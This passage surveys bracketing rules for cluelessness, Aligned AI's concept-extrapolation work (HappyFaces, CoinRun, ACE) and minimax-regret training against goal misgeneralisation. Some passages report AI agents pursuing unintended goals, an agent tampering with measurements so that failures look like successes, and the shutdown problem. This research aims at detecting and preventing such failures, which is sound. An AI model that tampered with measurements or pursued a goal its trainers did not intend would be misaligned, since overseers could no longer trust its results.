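Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the consequences about which a person is clueless and deciding on the rest. DiGiovanni is one of the paper's four authors. Their main example, adapted from Mogensen, is a choice between a charity that provides malaria nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving a child from malaria may increase the population, which could help the economy or use up natural resources. Suppose that depletion would cost future generations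 100 and that they would otherwise gain 50. The probability of depletion is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, and somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 if she pays for nets. (The paper uses 0.3 to 0.8, but then nets could never be the better option for future generations.)

| Who is affected | Malaria nets | Wish | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Nets |
| Seriously ill child | 0 | 1 | Wish |
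| Future generations | −70 to 20 | 5 | Unclear |
| Everyone | −60 to 30 | 6 | Unclear |
| Everyone except future generations | 10 | 1 | Nets |

The donor cannot compare the totals, so she brackets out the effects on future generations and buys the nets. She does not assume that those effects cancel out. According to Kollin and colleagues, people are generally more clueless about distant effects than near ones, so bracketing tends to favour near-term work over longtermist projects.

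The rule has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately and ignores everyone for whom the better option is unclear. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare can be compared. Both versions give the same result for the nets, but their results can differ when unclear effects on individuals add up to a clear effect on the group. In the next example, the welfare of Ann, Ben and Cara depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

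| Plan and event | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Plan A, if it does not | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Plan B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan B, if it does not | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Plan B produces more total welfare than plan A whatever happens. It is unclear which plan is better for Ben or for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing excludes their welfare and selects plan A, which is better for Ann. Top-down bracketing can compare the total for all three people, so it selects plan B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

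The joint second-place essay by Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people, not from groups. DiGiovanni said that the essay had moved him towards this view, though he thought single moments in a person's life might be more suitable than whole people. Mogensen pointed out that one could use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would receive 20 under plan B. Twiggy is certain to be worse off under plan A, so the case for plan A depends on describing the beneficiaries as Ann, Ben and Cara.

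Both versions can also rank options in a circle, because they may set aside different people in each comparison. For a series of choices, Kollin and colleagues propose applying bracketing only to the plans that ordinary comparisons of total welfare allow. This prevents an agent from trading its way to an outcome that is worse for everyone. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) acknowledges that bracketing still lacks a satisfactory account of when an agent should gather information that might change which consequences it sets aside.

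### How to divide up the consequences

Mogensen's objection describes one case of bracketing's main weakness. A comment on Aitchison's essay makes the same point about the anti-malaria donation. The table illustrates it with an invented example in which the children saved gain 10, the animals they will eat lose 12, and the effect on everyone else is anywhere from −100 to 100.

| Way of dividing the consequences | Clear part | Unclear part, set aside | Verdict |
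|---|---|---|---|
| Children saved, and all others | Children: 10 | All others: −112 to 88 | Donate |
| Animals those children eat, and all others | Animals: −12 | All others: −90 to 110 | Do not donate |

The facts and the donor's beliefs are the same in both rows. Under top-down bracketing, if she counted the children, the animals they eat and everyone else as three separate groups, she would add 10 and −12 and conclude that she should not donate. She needs a reason to use one division instead of another.

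The most natural unit for bracketing is a person, but Clifton explains that this often fails because almost any action affects who is born. One group of future people would exist only if the donor buys nets, and another only if she grants the wish. If their lives would be happy, the first group favours the nets and the second favours the wish. Top-down bracketing can then yield two large groups with opposite verdicts, so it gives no guidance.

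Dividing the future into regions of space and time instead makes guidance more likely. Either choice might lead to a happy person in a given region, so it is unclear which option is better there, and the donor can set the region aside. But regions do not seem to matter morally in themselves. Clifton concludes that the units that give guidance are hard to justify, and that the most easily justified ones may not give any.

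### Setting aside moral views

DiGiovanni tries to avoid this difficulty in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Many people are unsure which moral theory is right, or think that several contain some truth. A common proposal is to score each action by every view a person finds plausible and average the scores, weighted by each view's plausibility to her. If one view gives an action an extremely wide range of scores, the average will usually have a wide range too.

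Suppose someone gives 0.9 weight to an impartial view and 0.1 to following her conscience, and asks whether it would be wrong to kick a puppy. On the impartial view, the kick's score could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, because it might, for instance, inspire a bystander to work harder on AI safety, with unknown results. On the view that she should follow her conscience, its score is −10. The weighted average ranges from −901 to 899, so she cannot say that kicking the puppy is wrong, even though neither view recommends it.

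Metanormative bracketing sets aside whole moral views instead of particular consequences. An agent using it looks for the largest group of views whose combined scores favour one action. If she is deciding whether to kick a puppy and that group contains only her conscience, she should not kick the puppy. A view includes principles about belief and decision-making as well as a moral theory, so consequentialist bracketing can be one of the views that remain. It could then favour saving two drowning children instead of one.

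The rule's verdict can still depend on how an agent divides up her views. In an example DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer who has found a dangerous design flaw can tell the press or report it internally. If she counts her views as two, slightly partial consequentialism and virtue ethics, both actions are permissible. If she splits each into two narrower views with the same total weight, only one action is permissible. DiGiovanni leaves open how serious this problem is in general, but argues that the rule will prohibit obviously immoral acts however she divides her views.

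DiGiovanni also thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours near-term work. A longtermist could object that a person may give some weight to a view with precise estimates of the far future, and that this view could dominate the decision even if its weight is small. For example, if the view has a weight of 0.01 and a project scores 10,000 under it, the project's weighted score is 100. If a near-term view has a weight of 0.2 and the alternative scores 10 under it, the alternative's weighted score is only 2. DiGiovanni answers that these scores are not on the same scale, since weaker reasons support the longtermist estimates. His practical conclusion therefore depends on a disputed comparison between moral views, which metanormative bracketing does not supply.

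### Replies that depend on unawareness

Several of these replies also apply to arguments for cluelessness that do not rely on unawareness. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) makes such an argument from the importance and obscurity of indirect effects, together with the maximality rule. Thornley's coin toss and Vinding's degrees of justification would work equally well against it. So would both kinds of bracketing, since they need only a set of probability distributions, whatever the reason the set is so wide. The alternative readings of impartiality and most of the Learning Trap's results are similarly general.

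Kollin and colleagues use the literature on unawareness to explain why the set of distributions should be wide. They allow for a catch-all in their model and cite Steele and Stefánsson. They also note Wenmackers and Romeijn's suggestion to give the catch-all no probability at all, but consider it excessive. Once the set is specified, however, the bracketing rules treat the catch-all like any other hypothesis.

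West's reply depends most directly on how awareness grows. West assumes that a person cannot predict which way her estimates will change. This assumption resembles Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection, but West supports it with a betting argument and with research on how machines can reason about unproved mathematical statements. Awareness Reflection requires a well-defined expected future estimate. Someone who has merely failed to combine facts she already knows may have one, but early industrialists, who had no concept of a greenhouse effect, could not have formed one by thinking longer about the facts they had.

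## What the three lines of work produced and who has taken them up

Stuart Armstrong turned from theory to experiments after he left Oxford University for the company Aligned AI. He told AXRP that how easily people's values extend to new situations is far more an experimental question than a theoretical one. He and his colleagues have since built a benchmark and an algorithm. The work on open-minded updatelessness and cluelessness consists of definitions, decision rules and arguments, so one can judge its influence only by who discusses and uses it.

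### From model splintering to concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the solution to model splintering concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept defined in one context to a wider one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the definition of death. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Heart surgery then made it possible to stop a heart without the other two. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. Most people now use brain death instead, and they would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

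When the concept is part of a goal, Franklin and colleagues call the process value extrapolation. Armstrong's favourite example of a success is the statement that all men are created equal. Those who wrote it did not mean it to include votes for women, but he thinks the suffragettes' position still follows fairly directly from it. He also acknowledges that the reasoning is circular, because judging whether someone has extended a value well depends on values that have to be extended too.

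Armstrong has a reason to think machines could do this. Suppose an AI learns its goal from videos of happy and sad people. The hypothesis that best fits its data is that it should produce videos of happy people. But an AI with a good model of the world could almost as easily consider that the videos show real people, whose happiness is the goal. That hypothesis fits the data far better than one about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If the intended goal usually comes second, designers would only have to rule out the first hypothesis. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proved it. The company's experiments test a much smaller version of the idea, in which a program must find two interpretations of its training data instead of one.

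### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI described its first test in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The benchmark uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face is marked "HAPPY" and every other face is marked "SAD". A program trained on them might therefore be classifying expressions or reading the words. A second, unlabelled set also includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY".

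The program has to produce two classifiers, one for each interpretation. A person can then choose between them by answering one question about a conflicting photograph. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled photographs in which the face and the word conflict. The task is harder at a low mix rate because the program has fewer of these photographs to learn from.

The program's score is its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. A score of 75 per cent means little, because the program can reach it even if both classifiers read the text, with one right every time and the other right half the time. Aligned AI reported 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and a normalised average of 0.903 across mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. It compared its method with DivDis, which Lee et al. presented in *Diversify and Disambiguate* at the International Conference on Learning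 Representations, a refereed machine learning conference. DivDis also learns several hypotheses that fit the labelled data, then uses a little extra information to choose one. It works best at a mix rate of about 50 per cent.

The HappyFaces benchmark comes close to a mechanical version of awareness growth. An ideal Bayesian would have included both interpretations in its prior before seeing any conflicting photograph. An ordinary image classifier would learn one interpretation and ignore the unlabelled photographs. A program that does well on the benchmark forms the second interpretation only when the unlabelled photographs make it relevant.

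One reader thought the task had more to do with clustering, a standard way of sorting unlabelled data into groups. A program could sort the photographs into four clusters, use the labels to identify two of them, and combine the four in the two possible ways. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model of a monitoring tool, which would alert engineers when the features used by a working system had splintered. The reader's objection still points to a limitation, because the designers told the program to look for exactly two interpretations. Armstrong acknowledged to AXRP that this number depends on a human judging which features matter.

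### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learn to run to the right, and that they run past the coin if someone moves it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this in *CoinRun* and tested a remedy, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. Their baseline was a program that moved and jumped to the right at random and picked up the coin only if it was in the way.

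The ACE agent had the same initial training. It then explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and saved images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE used these images and the original training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other version, a person looked at one image of success under each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

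| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent probably beat the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to collect the coin. This is good evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal.

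The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels and closed only about a third of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent trained on real rewards with the coin in random places, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from a lack of skill. They also described ACE as proprietary and did not explain how it found the two candidates, which made the result hard for others to check.

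Fortune (2023) covered the experiment and compared the problem to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing the road. According to Fortune, the car's training data had shown pedestrians only at crosswalks, so its software had learned to recognise crosswalks instead of people.

A reader of the CoinRun results questioned whether dangerous systems would have this problem. The reader argued that an AI able to do scientific research should notice that its training had not distinguished the coin from the right-hand wall, and could then run an experiment or ask someone. An AI that could not do this would be less of a threat. But a capable agent that already wants to go right might understand that its trainers meant the coin and not care.

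### How ACE finds a second concept

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) finally explained the ACE algorithm in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE trains two classifiers together, both of which have to give the correct answers on the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, it finds the examples on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently.

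Suppose there are 200 unlabelled faces and the user assumes that at least 10 per cent of them are conflicting, split equally between the two kinds of conflict. ACE then selects ten faces for each kind. For one face, the first classifier gives "happy" a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.4, so the probability that the first answers "happy" and the second "sad" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If this is among the ten highest probabilities for that kind of conflict, ACE pushes the first classifier towards "happy" and the second towards "sad". It pushes the classifiers apart only on the faces it selects, so they can still agree about ordinary ones. A small initial difference between the classifiers can grow into two separate concepts this way.

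DivDis instead trains the classifiers toward statistically independent answers, and another rival, D-BAT, trains them to disagree as much as possible. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE gives the correct pair of concepts the best possible score whenever the user's assumed minimum is no higher than the true mix rate. The same holds for DivDis only if the concepts are independent in the new data, and for D-BAT only if they always conflict.

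Tests on six image and text datasets, with mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent, supported this. With an assumed minimum of 10 per cent, ACE did better than competing methods when the true rate was 10 per cent, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50 per cent, it did best when the true rate was 50 per cent or more and did poorly below that. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the user assumes 50, ACE has to create disagreement about many examples on which the two concepts agree.

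Daniels and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. Here the training data included some birds on the wrong background, so bird type and background were strongly but not perfectly correlated. The table shows each method's accuracy when the training labels described only the birds. The last column is for the combination of bird and background on which the method identified birds least accurately.

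| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assumed minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assumed minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's advantage over DivDis at identifying birds is smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs. ACE's clear success was learning the second concept, the background, even though none of the labels described it.

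The last experiment is closer to a practical safety problem. An AI agent might tamper with the measurements people use to check its work, so that a bad outcome looks good. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing method scored 0.985 on one dataset and 0.961 on the other. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first and did less well on the second, but beat DivDis on both. ACE also used less information, because it ignored all the measurements the agent might have altered.

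Its main weakness is that someone has to set the assumed minimum. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not make the classifiers fit noticeably worse. They admit that they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for "noticeably". The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case neither matches the intended concept.

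People outside Aligned AI have contributed to ACE, including researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their work is more collaboration than independent adoption, because the lead author had already worked on the CoinRun paper and Aligned AI partly funded the research.

### Training on the cases where goals conflict

Other researchers have approached goal misgeneralisation through training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

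Standard training maximises the average reward, which a rare kind of maze barely affects. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best score might produce such a mouse. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the mazes it meets later have the cheese elsewhere, and that going to the corner can reduce its reward by at least 0.8 in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the mouse's average reward could then fall short of the best possible by more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

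They propose minimising regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. A second theorem shows that an agent trained to within 0.01 of the best score by this standard will be within 0.01 of the best average reward for any later mixture of the same mazes.

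The experiments partly confirmed this. When the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training failed until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest method succeeded in all three of the paper's games even when only 0.001 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals. However, it calculated regret using a program that solved each maze exactly. In a game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate regret from experience did worse than standard training.

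The adversary finds the mazes that expose the wrong goal, so the designers can be unaware, in the sense used in unawareness theory, that the mouse might be learning to go to the corner. But they need a maze generator that can produce these mazes and a reward that is correct in them. The theorem does not cover situations outside the generator's range. When revealing cases are available, the remedy can be simple. Langosco and colleagues had prevented the failure in a version of CoinRun by moving the coin in only 2 per cent of training levels. ACE is more useful when nobody can provide correct rewards in the new situation but unlabelled data from it are available.

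### Whether the experiments needed Armstrong's formalism

None of these experiments used Armstrong's model of features, environments and probabilities, {F, E, Q}. The CoinRun paper took its definitions from Langosco and colleagues, who describe an agent by its states, actions and rewards. Daniels and colleagues define their problem using a labelled distribution and an unlabelled one, and mention model splintering once, as a name for when a model built for the first distribution stops working on the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use their own formalism and do not cite Armstrong's. Machine learning researchers already had a related term, underspecification, for when several predictors fit the data equally well.

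One can still translate the experiments into Armstrong's notation. In HappyFaces, the conflicting photographs are new environments with no counterpart in the old model, and the mix rate is the probability that the new model assigns them, like the 0.2 that the filmgoer gives to dramas. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine that probability, and ACE does not derive the mix rate from a theory either. The user must assume a minimum or estimate one from unlabelled examples, and the filmgoer has no such examples when a friend first mentions dramas.

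The experiments did keep one of Armstrong's practical recommendations, that an agent should reinterpret its original training data whenever it discovers a new distinction. ACE keeps using the labelled data and uses the unlabelled data to identify which features can occur separately.

### Who has used open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues published a post with informal definitions and an example that proves their ideal of optimality can conflict with avoiding exploitation. They proposed no algorithm. They said they might write a more rigorous sequel about when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. They also suggested using Pettigrew's work on logically imperfect agents to cover discoveries in logic and mathematics.

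Their acknowledgements thank the unawareness theorist Burkhard Schipper for comments, but this does not show that he endorsed the work or used it in his own research. They also thank Martín Soto, who later wrote about open-minded updatelessness.

Abram Demski's use of the idea is stronger evidence of influence, because he developed new proposals from it for how an AI should learn its prior. But he adopted only the willingness to revise a prior, and left out what Macé and colleagues had taken from economics.

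Their work is also directly connected to the debate about cluelessness, because all three authors later wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* with Anthony DiGiovanni, who had commented on the earlier post. Since the two lines of research share most of their authors, their common interest in unawareness is not a sign that separate groups arrived at it independently.

### Cluelessness and unawareness in academic philosophy

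The Global Priorities Institute's 2024 research agenda for philosophers asked how people should respond to future possibilities they cannot imagine, such as unforeseen scientific discoveries, and what this implies for attempts to improve the distant future. The agenda draws directly on the theory of unawareness, citing Richard Bradley, Steele and Stefánsson, and de Canson. It also asked whether people can ever be confident that they have not overlooked an important possibility. Any case in which they can would be an exception to DiGiovanni's argument.

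Another question on the agenda was whether simple rules could guide decisions about the far future. Policy analysts already have methods for deep uncertainty, but these usually cover only a few decades.

The agenda shows that academics already considered the question worth studying. It is not evidence that they had taken up DiGiovanni's argument, because he published his series of posts the following year. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, so it did not carry out much of this programme itself. According to its closing statement, a community of interested researchers will continue parts of its work.

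The institute's final list of publications includes several works on cluelessness, but no title on it mentions unawareness. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. The list also includes working papers by Alan Hájek on cluelessness and counterfactuals (2024) and by David Thorstad and Mogensen on rules of thumb for clueless agents (2020). Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill's "Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty", written for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* in 2024, is on the list as well. It too came out before DiGiovanni's series.

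Academic philosophers have since engaged with his argument through the 2026 essay competition. Mogensen, who helped judge it, and Elliott Thornley, who won it, had both worked at the institute. Their participation is a better sign of academic interest than the number of entries, because the prizes gave people a reason to enter even if they did not find the argument important.

The paper on bracketing by Kollin and colleagues is a working paper, which the Center on Long-Term Risk offers as a PDF without naming a journal. Impartial Partially wrote a prize-winning defence of bracketing. A competition entry applied bracketing to poor animal welfare and argued that people should first ask why they are uncertain. Some uncertainty reflects a limit on what anyone can know, but some exists because institutions have had little interest in finding out. Setting aside the second kind could reward those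 institutions for their neglect.

### Decision theory applied to AI

Economists and philosophers have also applied other parts of decision theory to AI. The minimax regret rule used in the maze experiments goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who discussed it in 1951. Savage's agent has a complete list of possible states of the world but does not know which one is true. Similarly, the adversary in the maze experiments chooses from a fixed range of mazes. The rule deals with uncertainty, and it helps with unawareness only when the list of states happens to include the cases the designers overlooked.

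Thornley has worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that will let people switch it off. In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, he presents it as a puzzle for decision theorists, and in a working paper from the same year he proposes incomplete preferences as the solution. An agent has incomplete preferences if there are options it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. DiGiovanni reaches incomplete preferences from unawareness and treats them as a problem for people who want to do good, whereas Thornley would deliberately design AI systems to have them.

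The institute's economics list includes *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, a 2024 working paper by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen. An agent with imperfect recall forgets something it once knew, such as whether it has already faced the same choice. This also differs from unawareness, because a forgetful agent can still consider both possibilities and give each a probability. Alice could not do this for the crazy predictor before she had thought of it.
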